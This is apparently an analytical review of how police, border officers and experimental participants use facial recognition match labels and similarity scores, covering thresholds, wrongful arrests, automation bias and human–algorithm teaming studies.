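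An officer may doubt a match and still send somebody after the person, because the chance to do so is about to disappear and a mistaken stop seems less serious than a missed suspect. This is a different problem from believing the machine too readily. In signal detection theory, it is a shift in criterion, and it may be deliberate. A score could make the officer's estimate of the odds more accurate, but it would not settle how likely a match has to be before the police stop somebody. The official standard was "the balance of probability", meaning more likely right than wrong. Officers fell well short of it, with 14 of 22 stops mistaken.

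More time for thought would not always have produced a better decision. At the second Soho deployment, one officer left the van at once to stop a person the system had flagged, while colleagues kept studying the images and were concluding that the two faces differed too much in age. The identity check then confirmed the match, the only correct one that day. In one Romford alert, the control room rejected a match, but officers on the street stopped the person anyway and found that the system had been right. Both cases could easily have ended in under-reliance, with a person overruling a correct result.

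Fussey and colleagues interpret the London figures as a tendency for officers to cede their discretion to the algorithm. But operators in South Wales rejected 97% of alerts at the Champions League final, so it is hard to treat this as a general habit. Perhaps the number of alerts explains much of the difference. A team that gets one alert in an hour has time to pursue it, whereas a team that gets hundreds in a day has to be selective and soon learns that most are wrong. Fussey and colleagues also suggest that officers' willingness to intervene may vary with the number of alerts, which depends on how the police have set up the system.

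### Scores, thresholds and workload

The London trials used a threshold of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, as the manufacturer recommended. South Wales started at the same value and later raised it to 0.59. More recently, POST has reported that some British police systems use 0.6, and the National Physical Laboratory has recommended 0.64. The London results suggest that even differences this small matter a great deal.

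Fussey and Murray list the score, the officers' decision and the outcome for each alert in the last four deployments. The totals below leave out the alerts they excluded from their analysis and use the higher score where an alert had two.

| Score | Alerts | Accepted | People stopped | Match confirmed | Match wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.59 | 28 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.60 or higher | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

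With a threshold of 0.60, operators would have had nine alerts to examine instead of 37. They would have missed two of the eight people correctly matched, and avoided eight of the nine mistaken stops. A threshold of 0.64 would have left three alerts, all of them correct, but five of the eight correct matches would have disappeared. (Later versions of an algorithm may score faces differently, so nobody should apply these results directly to a current system.)

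Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.55 would have roughly quadrupled the operators' work. Of the 28 additional alerts, officers rejected 14, four were for people they lost in the crowd, eight led to mistaken stops and two were correct matches. Whether two correct matches justify the extra work and eight mistaken stops depends on who the wanted people are and what they might do.

Officers accepted seven of the nine alerts with scores of 0.60 or above, and half of those with lower scores. Seeing the scores may not have influenced them, since pairs of faces with higher scores generally look more alike and officers would probably have accepted more of them anyway. With only nine alerts in the higher group, the difference could also be due to chance.

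Officers judged 14 of the 28 alerts in the lower-scoring group credible, but only two of the ten people they managed to stop were correctly matched, compared with six of seven in the higher-scoring group. The score therefore contained useful information that the officers' decisions did not reflect. If the officers saw the scores, they gave them too little weight, and if they did not, there is a good case for showing them or for raising the threshold. A higher threshold would have removed most of the bad alerts without adding to the officers' work.

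Field observation cannot settle which of those remedies would work better, because it only shows how people acted on the display they had, under real pressure and with real consequences. To learn how they would have acted with another display, researchers would have to give the same alerts to comparable officers with and without the score. They would also need to know the true identity of the people officers decided not to stop, and to record what officers thought of the two faces before learning that the system had matched them.

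### From a database search to an arrest

An investigator searching a database doesn't have to decide before a passer-by is out of sight, and could in principle take hours over a result, but workloads may not allow it. The passport officers studied by White, Dunn and colleagues checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day, which would leave about seven minutes for each list in a seven-hour day. Criminal searches often have no threshold, so they can fill the screen with candidates even when none is a good match.

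The detective on the case may never see that screen. Home Office guidance on searching its face databases limits the task to specialists with bespoke training, such as caseworkers who process requests from the police. This helps because most people are bad at comparing strangers' faces, but it also means that the person who sees the list and any scores does not decide whether to make an arrest. Unless the specialist passes on how strong the match was and how similar the other candidates looked, the detective receives only a name.

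By March 2026, at least nine people in the United States were known to have been wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. The first widely known case was Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. An analyst at the Michigan State Police had run the search with a still from the shop's security camera and sent Detroit police a report with an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The report stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or grounds for an arrest.

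The police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the recording but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked him out. This identification depended heavily on the search result. The software had selected Williams from a very large collection because he resembled the man in the recording, so somebody who knew only the recording was likely to pick him too, whether or not he was the thief. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed not to arrest people based solely on a search result, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

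The written warning was clear and correct, but it failed. One weakness is that such a warning appears on strong and weak leads alike, so detectives learn nothing from it about a particular case. A score would vary from case to case, but it might have made matters worse unless the detective knew how often a search of that size returns an equally high score for an innocent person.

### Identification by phone

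At the two Romford deployments, the Metropolitan Police gave officers on the street handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room. Officers could also use the devices to photograph a person and compare the picture with the watchlist. The police intended the devices partly as a second check, since an officer could compare the watchlist photograph with the person in front of them.

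The control room received only matches that scored at least 0.55, but the handheld devices had no threshold. They showed officers a ranked list that also included watchlist entries the main system had ruled out for scoring below that level. The list always had a top candidate, even when nobody on it resembled the person in the street.

The second check sometimes replaced the first. At the final deployment, officers with handheld devices made the decisive judgement on five of the nine alerts that led to an attempted stop. In at least one case the control room had already rejected the match, and in another it was still deliberating. The system had matched two of the five people correctly and three incorrectly. Five cases are too few to show whether the street officers judged better or worse than the control room, which was right about one of the three people stopped on its own decisions that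 day. The cases do show that a second reviewer adds protection only if both reviewers have to agree, and that mistaken stops become more likely if either can order one.

The same design questions apply to Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US immigration agents use to photograph people and search government records. An agent who gets a name back needs to know whether the match score passed a strict threshold or was only the highest in the database.

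## How far do people follow a plain match label?

When an officer in the field accepts a false match, it is hard to tell whether the label swayed the officer or the two faces looked alike. Experimenters can separate these explanations by showing the same pair of faces to some people with the correct label and to others with the incorrect one.

Fysh and Bindemann ran three such experiments, each with 30 students. Every student judged 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed two different people. A label in the corner of the screen read "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow. The label was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and unresolved on 20%. The students knew that some labels would be wrong. In the first experiment the researchers told them to ignore the labels, and in the second to check each pair carefully before answering. The table gives the share of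 pairs the students judged correctly.

| Instruction and type of pair | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels: same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels: different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair: same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair: different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels swayed even the students who were trying to ignore them. They had more effect on the students who were checking each pair, especially when the faces belonged to different people. On those pairs, a wrong label cut accuracy from 69% to 48%, while a correct one barely helped. Mistaking two different people for the same person is the error that lets an impostor through at a border.

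The third experiment simulated an operator who has learned to trust the system. Students got feedback on their answers in the first third of the task and saw no wrong labels until the last third. In that last third, they were 25 percentage points less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones on same-person pairs, and 39 points less accurate on different-person pairs. The 39-point figure is rough because each student saw only one mislabelled different-person pair. Gate operators see a far longer run of correct labels than these students did, so they may well trust the system more.

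People did not always follow the label. In the second experiment, students rejected 15% of the correct labels on same-person pairs and 30% of those on different-person pairs.

### Less attention, or a lower standard of proof?

A label could mislead people by drawing their attention away from the faces, which should lower their sensitivity (d′). Or they might examine the faces as well as they would without the label but require less evidence before agreeing with it, which would change only their criterion.

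Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how far people follow a match label on 376 volunteers in Maryland, leaving out 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of faces on paper, using a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and the researchers told them that the decision came either from a computer or from another person. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

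| Label | Answered "same" to same-person pairs | Answered "same" to different-person pairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted the criterion but had little effect on sensitivity. Sensitivity (d′) was slightly lower with the "same person" label, but the difference was within the margin of error. On average, a label shifted the rating by 0.39 of a step, which is modest but enough to move some people from unsure to fairly sure. It made no difference whether the label came from a computer or a person, even though 18% of volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications and only 8% said they distrusted a computer's.

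Making the label less conspicuous could help if it distracted operators from the faces, but it would do little for operators who look properly and then give the label too much weight. Operators can reasonably demand less evidence before agreeing with a system that is usually right, but a plain label leads them to lower their standard equally for a pair that barely reached the threshold and a pair that scored far above it. A display that showed the strength of the match could, in principle, lead them to lower it a lot for strong matches and only a little for weak ones.

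People can also gain from labels without seeing the faces any better. If the labels had been right 95% of the time and the volunteers had reacted to them in the same way, the volunteers would have answered "same" to 71.7% of same-person pairs and 17.4% of different-person pairs. Their overall d′ would have been about 1.51 instead of 1.39, still far below the d′ of about 3.29 for a system that is right 95% of the time.

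### Better than alone, worse than the system

The labels in both experiments were wrong far more often than a good system's would be, and the researchers had assigned the errors to arbitrary pairs. A real system makes its false matches on the different-person pairs with the highest scores. Carragher and Hancock (2022) therefore started from a real algorithm's scores in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. The algorithm had judged all 168 pairs in their test correctly, so they reversed its answer on the pairs that scored closest to its threshold.

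Participants recruited online judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 with the computer's answer, "same" or "different", on the screen. Control groups did both halves alone and did not improve. Four of the five experiments showed only this label, and the other added a similarity score.

| System's accuracy | What differed between groups | People alone | People with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Knew the system's accuracy | 75.5% | 83.5% |
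| 92.9% | Knew the system's accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Knew only that "most" answers were right | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Knew the system's accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Knew only that "most" answers were right | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 90.5% | System erred on pairs easy for people | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | System erred on pairs hard for people | 76.5% | 83.1% |

With an accurate system, people's accuracy rose by seven or eight percentage points but stayed well below the system's own. Participants in the first row knew that the computer would be right 97.6% of the time and could have matched that by copying every answer, but they got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong on average. The system got only two wrong, so participants must have overruled a correct answer on at least 12 of those 14 pairs.

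Under-reliance thus reduced these people's accuracy far more than over-reliance did, though both occurred. When the label was wrong, accuracy fell by about 15 points on pairs showing different people and 5 points on pairs showing the same person. These figures are rough because they come from only four pairs of faces.

Carragher and Hancock expected people to outperform the system if it made mistakes obvious to a human. In their last experiment, one version of the system erred only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly unaided. Participants still did worse than the system, and a wrong label lowered their accuracy even on these easy pairs. Overall, they did no better than participants whose system erred on the hardest pairs. This is a serious problem for human review at passport gates, which relies on officers to catch such obvious mistakes.

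The system that was right only 54.8% of the time did not measurably reduce people's accuracy, even when they did not know how unreliable it was. Carragher and Hancock suggest that participants sensed its unreliability, which is possible, but the averages do not establish it. A label that is right about half the time helps on roughly as many pairs as it harms, so average accuracy would barely change even if people followed it quite readily. For instance, Howard and colleagues' volunteers were about as accurate with uninformative labels as without any, although the labels did shift their answers.

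### Trust

If people lose accuracy mainly by overruling a good system, those who trust it more should do better. Carragher and colleagues tested this with 160 people, who judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with labels from a system that was 95% accurate. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. The 130 participants who said beforehand that they trusted the system typically gained 10 percentage points, and the 30 who did not trust it gained about 6.

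However, participants who trusted the system corrected fewer of its two errors in the labelled half, an average of 1.06, compared with 1.33 for those who distrusted it. Without labels, both groups had judged about 1.55 of two comparable pairs correctly. Overall, the 160 participants corrected an average of 1.1 of the system's two errors and added about 2.6 new ones.

Most participants foresaw this outcome. Although they knew that the system was 95% accurate, they predicted on average that they would reach only 81.5% with its help, and just 12 expected to do better than the system. Some did do better, which is the purpose of human review. Of the 160 participants, 22 made only one mistake and 15 made none. These people tended to be good at matching faces unaided, and participants who trusted the system more also generally did better. Because there were only two system errors to correct, some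 of the perfect scores may be partly due to luck.

Another 37 participants matched the system's accuracy exactly. Eight of them accepted every label. Eight others corrected both of the system's errors but overruled two correct labels, which offset the gain.

### Time pressure and difficult faces

Operators at a gate or in a surveillance van often have only seconds to look. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The faces then disappeared, and participants answered, saw the system's label and answered again. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

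At two seconds, the label raised accuracy from 62.8% to 77.6%, and at ten seconds from 67.6% to 79.8%. Participants changed their answers more often at two seconds, mainly because more of their first answers were wrong and so conflicted with the label. On pairs with wrong labels, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial value at two seconds and by 31% at ten. That difference could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each speed. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, found no reliable effect of time pressure.

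Whether participants switched to the system's answer depended largely on how confident they were in their own. If their first answer was a guess, they switched on 30% of the pairs where the system was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. If they had been definite, they switched on 6.7% in both cases. Deferring when unsure is sensible, but it gives no protection against system errors on difficult pairs. Participants could not see how confident the system was or look at the faces again.

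*Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) varied both the difficulty of the faces and the accuracy of the system. The study put 320 people into 16 groups of 20, and each group judged 30 pairs. Most groups then saw a suggestion and could change their answers. The suggestion came with a similarity score, so it was not a plain label. But the researchers produced wrong suggestions by reversing the score, for example from 0.9 to 0.1, so wrong suggestions looked as certain as right ones and people could not use the score to spot errors.

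| System's accuracy | Normal pairs: before and after advice | Hard pairs: before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71%, then 80% | 58%, then 65% |
| 50% | 69%, then 66% | 55%, then 56% |
| 5% | 64%, then 61% | 54%, then 38% |

People mostly resisted a system that was nearly always wrong when the pairs were normal, but on hard pairs it misled them badly, and they rated it about as useful as the accurate one. Operators can therefore learn from experience how good their system is only when they can judge the faces for themselves.

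Other groups in the same study used a system whose accuracy fell from 95% to 5%. On normal pairs, its advice lowered participants' accuracy by four points when they did not know that the system had changed, and by one point when a message announced each change without indicating whether the system had improved or worsened. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues conclude that a simple notice can prevent automation bias. With 20 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the three-point gap is weak evidence for that, although such a notice would cost an agency very little.

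### What an ideal team could achieve

Since people and systems both make mistakes, a team could in theory do better than either. How much better depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose first that their evidence is independent, so that a pair which misleads the system is no more likely than any other to mislead the person. The best rule is then to add up the two pieces of evidence, giving each a weight in proportion to its d′. This produces

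d′ of the team = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the system²)

If d′ is 1.5 for the person and 3.0 for the system, the combined d′ is √(2.25 + 9), or about 3.35. When same-person and different-person pairs are equally common and nobody favours either answer, accuracy is the share of the standard normal curve below d′/2.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 77.3% |
| System alone | 93.3% |
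| Ideal person who sees only the system's label | 93.8% |
| Ideal person who sees the strength of the system's evidence | 95.3% |

The gap between the last two rows is the theoretical case for showing scores, since operators can weigh the system's evidence properly only if they know how strong it is. With only a label, the best they can do is accept it unless their own evidence against it is overwhelming. In this example, an ideal operator who sees only the label would overrule just 0.6% of the right labels and 16% of the wrong ones, improving on the system's accuracy by half a percentage point. With graded evidence, the improvement would be two points, which removes about 30% of the system's errors.

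Shared errors shrink that gain. If the two sets of evidence have a correlation of 0.3, the ideal team's d′ falls from 3.35 to about 3.07 and its accuracy to 93.7%. At a correlation of 0.5, the person in this example adds nothing. Carragher and Hancock found that the algorithm's scores had a correlation of 0.56 with people's accuracy on same-person pairs and −0.27 on different-person pairs, where higher scores went with more human errors. These figures describe averages over many people, so they cannot go directly into the calculation, but they show that assuming independence overstates the gain. Untrained reviewers often accepted high-scoring false matches, which also suggests that people and the algorithm share errors.

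People who see the system's match label perform well below the system alone. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people working alone had a d′ of 1.67, people with the label reached 2.34, and the system alone reached 3.96. An ideal team with independent, graded evidence would have reached about 4.30. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed data from these experiments, comparing them with a series of statistical models of collaboration.

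Someone who settled every disagreement with the system by tossing a coin would, on average, score halfway between their own accuracy and the system's, because one of the two is always right. For the five groups in the earlier table that had an accurate system, this benchmark is between 82.9% and 86.5%. Their actual accuracy ranged from 81.2% to 84.0%, and no group did noticeably better than its benchmark. Participants in the time-pressure study also scored about the same as their benchmark (78.9% against 78.8%). Only those in the trust study clearly exceeded it, with 91.3% against 88.6%. People evidently take some account of a label, but in most of these experiments they were little better than chance at deciding whether to follow it when they disagreed with it.

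### When to combine people and machines

An agency could have the operator rate each pair without seeing the system's answer, then have a computer average that rating with the system's score, so that the operator doesn't decide how much weight to give the system. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used existing data to work out when this helps. Their main test had 84 pairs of faces and 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students. They measured accuracy as Towler and colleagues did, but on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing scores 0.5. A second test had 20 pairs and 184 people.

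Averaging helped most when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. In the main test the machine scored 0.947, and people who scored up to 0.092 lower usually still improved the result. People who scored below that range usually made it worse. Phillips and colleagues therefore compared averaging for everyone with a selective rule that used the machine's answer alone when the gap was too wide.

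| Method | Main test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Averaged only with people close enough in accuracy | 0.969 | 0.975 |

Averaging the machine's scores with every person's raised mean performance in the main test, but about a quarter of the pairs did worse than the machine alone. In the second test, averaging lowered the mean too. Averaging can hurt because it gives both partners equal weight, while the ideal rule would give a weak partner little weight. If the evidence is independent and both partners use the scale the same way, averaging beats the stronger partner only when the weaker partner's d′ is more than 41% of the stronger partner's.

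The selective rule looks promising, but Phillips and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same people they then used to evaluate it, so the rule would probably do somewhat less well with new people. An agency would also have to test its operators regularly to know who qualified. The main test used an algorithm from 2015, and the more accurate the system, the fewer people will come close enough to its accuracy to improve its results.

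## Does a score improve on a label when two faces are compared?

In theory, an operator who sees how strong the system's evidence is can do better than one who sees only a match or non-match label. Several research groups have tested this with ordinary people comparing one pair of faces at a time. In most of these experiments accuracy hardly changed, though scores may affect how readily people answer "same" and how sure they feel.

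### A score beside the label

Carragher and Hancock ran the first comparison of a score and label with a label alone in 2022, as one of five experiments. They asked 48 people to judge 84 pairs of faces without help and another 84 with a display such as "0.75 (same)". Participants knew that the scale ran from 0 to 1, that the threshold was 0.5 and that the system was right on 97.6% of pairs. Another group had done the same task with only the label.

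Accuracy rose by 10.4 percentage points with the score (from 76.2% to 86.6%) and by 8.0 points with the label alone. Carragher and Hancock conclude that the score made no difference, since the gap of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. But their published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about five and a half compared with the label alone, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from the score but not a moderate one.

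They had expected the score to lower accuracy slightly, because people who saw a number close to the threshold might overrule a system that was nearly always right. The results did not support this.

The scores in this experiment separated the system's errors from its correct answers unusually well. Carragher and Hancock gave the system's two errors scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and no correct answer scored between 0.42 and 0.58. Anyone who accepted every label outside that range and judged the faces themselves inside it would have made at most two mistakes, but participants made about 11 on average. Nobody had told them how close to the threshold a score had to be before they should doubt the label, and they got no feedback from which to work it out.

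### Why rare impostors matter

Half of the pairs in that experiment were mismatches, whereas *You shall not pass* (2020) estimates that fewer than 1% of real passengers present a false document. Papesh and Goldinger's experiment showed that people miss a larger share of mismatches when these are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. People also tend to answer "same" more readily when mismatches are rare. In *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, whether mismatches made up 20% or 80% of the pairs.

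Leaning towards "same" is a sensible way to get more answers right. Suppose an operator has a d′ of 1.5 and wants as few errors as possible. If half the pairs are mismatches, the best criterion is 0, and the operator gets 77% of both kinds right. If only a tenth are mismatches, the best criterion is

c = ln(share of mismatches / share of matches) / d′ = ln(0.1 / 0.9) / 1.5 ≈ −1.46

With that criterion, the operator accepts 98.7% of genuine pairs, and overall accuracy rises from 77% to 91%. But the share of impostors the operator accepts also rises, from 23% to 76%. An agency that judged its officers by the percentage of correct decisions would reward them for adopting this criterion.

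Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested whether the effect persists when people have a label to help them. The 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, with 50%, 10% or 5% mismatches, without knowing these proportions. They showed little or no bias in the balanced block and a considerable bias towards "match" in the other two, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

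That is weak evidence that rare mismatches do no harm. The two unbalanced blocks contained only four and two mismatches, and every participant saw the same faces in the same block, so a few easy or difficult pairs could hide an effect. Kokje and colleagues also note that Papesh and Goldinger, who did find that people missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, had given their participants feedback.

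More people outperformed the system as mismatches became rarer: 13 in the balanced block, 26 when 10% of pairs were mismatches and 29 when 5% were. This is weak evidence of skill, because in the 5% block somebody who answered "match" to every pair would have got 38 right, while the system got 37.

### Scores and labels from a system that made no errors

Mueller and colleagues used scores from a real algorithm and kept mismatches rare. Of their 160 pairs of men's faces, assembled to reflect the ethnic mix of London, 16 were mismatches. In one experiment, 54 Londoners saw the system's similarity score. In the next, 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier faces. Participants judged each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", first without the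 system's result and then immediately with it.

The algorithm's own scores ran from −0.1 to 1, with a threshold of 0.3. Mueller and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5, because they thought people would find this easier. The conversion stretched the scale more below the threshold than above it. A pair 0.07 above the original threshold appeared as 0.55, but a pair 0.07 below it appeared as about 0.41.

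The system made no errors on these faces, so participants could have scored 100% by copying it, but nobody did. Both displays improved sensitivity by almost the same amount.

The groups did differ in their criterion, with people who saw labels leaning further towards "match" than those who saw scores. This bias was already strong in the label group in the first quarter of the task and levelled off about halfway through, but it grew much more slowly in the score group.

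Scores and labels also affected people's confidence differently. Mueller and colleagues expressed each change in a rating as a share of the largest change possible in that direction, so moving from 4 to 5 on the six-point scale counted as 0.5. Among people who saw scores, these changes correlated with the score at .68 for matches and .63 for mismatches. They became much surer when the score was far from the threshold and only a little surer when it was near. Among people who saw labels, the correlations were −.11 and .06, effectively zero. A label raised their confidence by about the same amount whether the system's evidence was strong or weak.

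Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend that operators always see the score. They are most concerned about operators failing to notice that two faces belong to different people, and cite the case of Shamima Begum, who left Britain in 2015 on her older sister's passport.

### Should operators always see the score?

The evidence for that recommendation is weakened by the fact that the two groups took part in consecutive experiments. Mueller and colleagues recruited both groups in the same way but did not randomly assign people to a display, so the people who saw labels may already have been more inclined to answer "match".

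Seeing the system's result shifted both groups towards "match", and the size of the shift did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = .25). The groups did differ in how strongly they leaned overall, including in the judgements they made before seeing the system's result for that pair.

This does not refute Mueller and colleagues. People who have just seen a long run of "match" labels may expect another and lean towards "match" before the next label appears. The faster drift in the label group supports that explanation. But a group that already leaned further towards "match" at the start would also differ in its overall level, and only random assignment could separate the two explanations.

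A further 111 people judged the same faces without any help from the system. They leaned towards "match" about as much as the label group did in its unaided judgements, and significantly more than the score group. If the groups are comparable, labels added little to the leaning that rare mismatches produce anyway, and scores held it back. That would be a useful effect at a border. (The comparison is imperfect, because these 111 people had already rated the similarity of every pair before they judged identity.)

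A more serious problem is that the system made no errors. Mueller and colleagues describe the label group as relatively overconfident on pairs near the threshold, but with a system that was always right, the extra confidence was justified. Caution helps when some results near the threshold are wrong, but in this experiment people who became cautious at a score of 0.52 could only do worse.

Nobody in the experiment saw a false match either, because all 16 mismatches scored below the threshold. False matches may be harder to catch than the mismatches in ordinary face tests. Edakoth and colleagues compared their reviewers' results with published results for the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose makers relied partly on human judges to choose the faces. Sensitivity was between 1.64 and 1.75 on the Glasgow test, compared with 1.24 for the highest-scoring false matches of the commercial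 algorithms.

Mueller and colleagues also found a possible reason why people overrule an accurate system. The 111 unaided participants rated the similarity of each pair of faces from 0 to 100. Their average ratings correlated with the algorithm's scores at .54 for matches and .43 for mismatches, although the second figure is based on 16 pairs and could be due to chance. An operator will therefore often see a high score beside two faces that don't look much alike. This may lead people to dismiss correct scores, but it could also help them notice something the algorithm missed.

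Distrust of artificial intelligence did not explain the overruling. In the label group, people's answers to a questionnaire about trust in the technology were unrelated to how much they improved. Those who were better at matching faces unaided tended to make better use of the system, gaining a larger share of the improvement available to them (a correlation of .37).

### Scores from a weak algorithm

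In *Optimizing face-matching with artificial intelligence (AI) through trust calibration*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, Ng (2024) tested the display of scores from a much less accurate system, the openly available algorithm FaceNet. These were dissimilarity scores, so a higher number meant that two faces were less alike.

In a pilot study, 32 students judged 40 pairs from the Kent Face Matching Test. Each pair combined a student identity photograph with a portrait taken at least three months earlier or later. One group saw the dissimilarity score without a label, and the other had no help.

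| | Matches judged correctly | Mismatches judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| Dissimilarity score | 64.7% | 59.7% |

Scores did not significantly change the percentage of correct answers, but the group that saw them had significantly lower sensitivity (d′). The criterion did not differ between the groups. d′ was about 0.93 without help and 0.62 with scores, calculated from the group averages.

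The algorithm ranked a random same-person pair above a random different-person pair 74% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.91. People and the algorithm were therefore about equally good, which is when combining them should help most. If their evidence had been independent, combining it ideally would have given a d′ of about 1.30. But the students who saw scores seem to have done worse than either people or the algorithm alone.

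The drop in sensitivity needs confirmation. Ng's statistical test has 62 degrees of freedom, which implies that it treated results from 32 people as 64 independent results, so the reported p-value of .024 is probably too low. Ng suggests that the brief instructions may have left some students unsure how to use the numbers.

Ng's next experiment compared a label alone with a label plus a dissimilarity score. Thirty-six people each used both displays. Ng used 100 matches and 8 mismatches from the longer version of the Kent test, and wrongly labelled 25 matches in each block as "different". The results cover only the matches.

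| | Label alone | Label and score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the label was right | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct answers when the label was wrong | 57.0% | 55.2% |
| Trust when the label was right (0 to 100) | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Trust when the label was wrong (0 to 100) | 45.6 | 45.8 |

None of the differences between the two displays was significant. Participants trusted the wrong labels much less than the right ones, but still followed the wrong ones more than 40% of the time. Ng attributes the fall in accuracy to the labels, though the faces may explain part of it. The wrong labels were on the matches that the algorithm had scored as least alike, and people probably found many of those difficult too.

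That choice also made the score a poor warning, because matching pairs wrongly labelled "different" generally had high dissimilarity scores, which tended to support the error. The experiment shows that merely displaying a number does not make people more sceptical, but it cannot show what they would do if the number gave them a good reason to doubt the label. It also does not cover false matches, because all the wrong labels were "different" labels on matching pairs.

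In both Ng's thesis and Mueller and colleagues' study, scores did not raise accuracy above what labels achieved. Their results on sensitivity seem to conflict, but Ng's pilot compared scores with no help at all, and its scores came from an algorithm that was often wrong. When a system is perfect, following it more closely can only help, but that may not be true of a weak one. Ng's thesis has no result to compare with Mueller and colleagues' finding about the criterion, because its comparison of displays left out the mismatches.

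### Scores when the system makes real errors

Another experiment by Kokje and colleagues is the most realistic test of showing a score beside a label. It also used FaceNet, but with easier photographs, on which FaceNet was right about 93% of the time, and it kept FaceNet's real errors. Seventy-five people judged 160 pairs on a six-point scale. For half of the pairs they saw only a label, and for the other half they also saw FaceNet's similarity score as a percentage. FaceNet was wrong on six pairs in each half, and most of these errors had scores close to the threshold, which should make a score useful.

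Accuracy was 1.13 percentage points higher with the score. All of the improvement came from pairs with correct labels, because people overruled those labels less often. On pairs with wrong labels, accuracy was slightly lower with the score, but that difference could be due to chance. In the researchers' statistical model, the score raised a typical participant's chance of a correct answer from about 96% to 97% when the label was right, and lowered it from about 70% to 64% when the label was wrong.

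The score therefore reduced under-reliance but had no measurable effect on over-reliance. Kokje and colleagues also report higher sensitivity (d′) with scores on the correctly labelled pairs. Because every label in that set is right, people who follow the labels more often will get a higher d′ without seeing the faces any better, so the result does not show that people were telling the faces apart better, as the paper suggests.

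Participants also gave more certain answers with the score, choosing "definite" more often and "likely" less often, whether the label was right or wrong. But when asked after each block, they did not report feeling more confident or finding the system more useful.

This seems to conflict with Mueller and colleagues' finding that scores made people cautious near the threshold. Kokje and colleagues propose that a score shown with a label strengthens belief in the label, while a score shown alone makes people weigh the evidence. This is plausible, but the two experiments differed in other ways. Mueller and colleagues' participants used a system that made no errors, and because they knew the threshold, they could easily turn each score into a label. A proper test would randomly assign people to see a score, a label or both from the same imperfect system, and none of these experiments did so.

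In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), overall accuracy was no different when people could choose whether to see the score than when it was always on the screen. In the study, 77 people judged 160 pairs of faces with labels. The score was always visible for half of the pairs, and participants could press a key to see it for the other half. They knew that a score above 60% counted as a match.

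People asked to see the score on 12% of the pairs with correct labels and 20% of those with wrong ones, so they had some sense of when to be suspicious. When they asked, they agreed with the system less often and made more mistakes on correctly labelled pairs. Kokje and colleagues conclude that scores were "actually detrimental", but the comparison does not establish this. People ask for a score when they already doubt the label, and they probably doubt it most on difficult faces, where they would have made more mistakes anyway.

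The same paper states that scores did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice in any of three earlier studies, including the one by Mueller and colleagues. This is true but slightly misleading, because the system in Mueller and colleagues' study gave no wrong advice. Only the other two studies tested this, and both included few system errors. There were two per person in Carragher and Hancock's study and six in each condition of Kokje and colleagues' earlier experiment, so a modest improvement in people's ability to catch errors could have gone unnoticed in both.

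### One accuracy figure for the whole system

An agency could tell operators how accurate the system is overall instead of showing them a score for each pair. This figure might help them decide how much to trust the system, but they cannot use it to work out which results to doubt. If it makes them more sceptical, they would probably reject more correct labels as well as more incorrect ones.

Kokje and colleagues tested this with 94 students, who judged four blocks of 48 face pairs. In one block they had no help. In the other three they saw labels from what they believed were three different systems, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy. All the labels came from the same algorithm, which was right on about 93% of the pairs.

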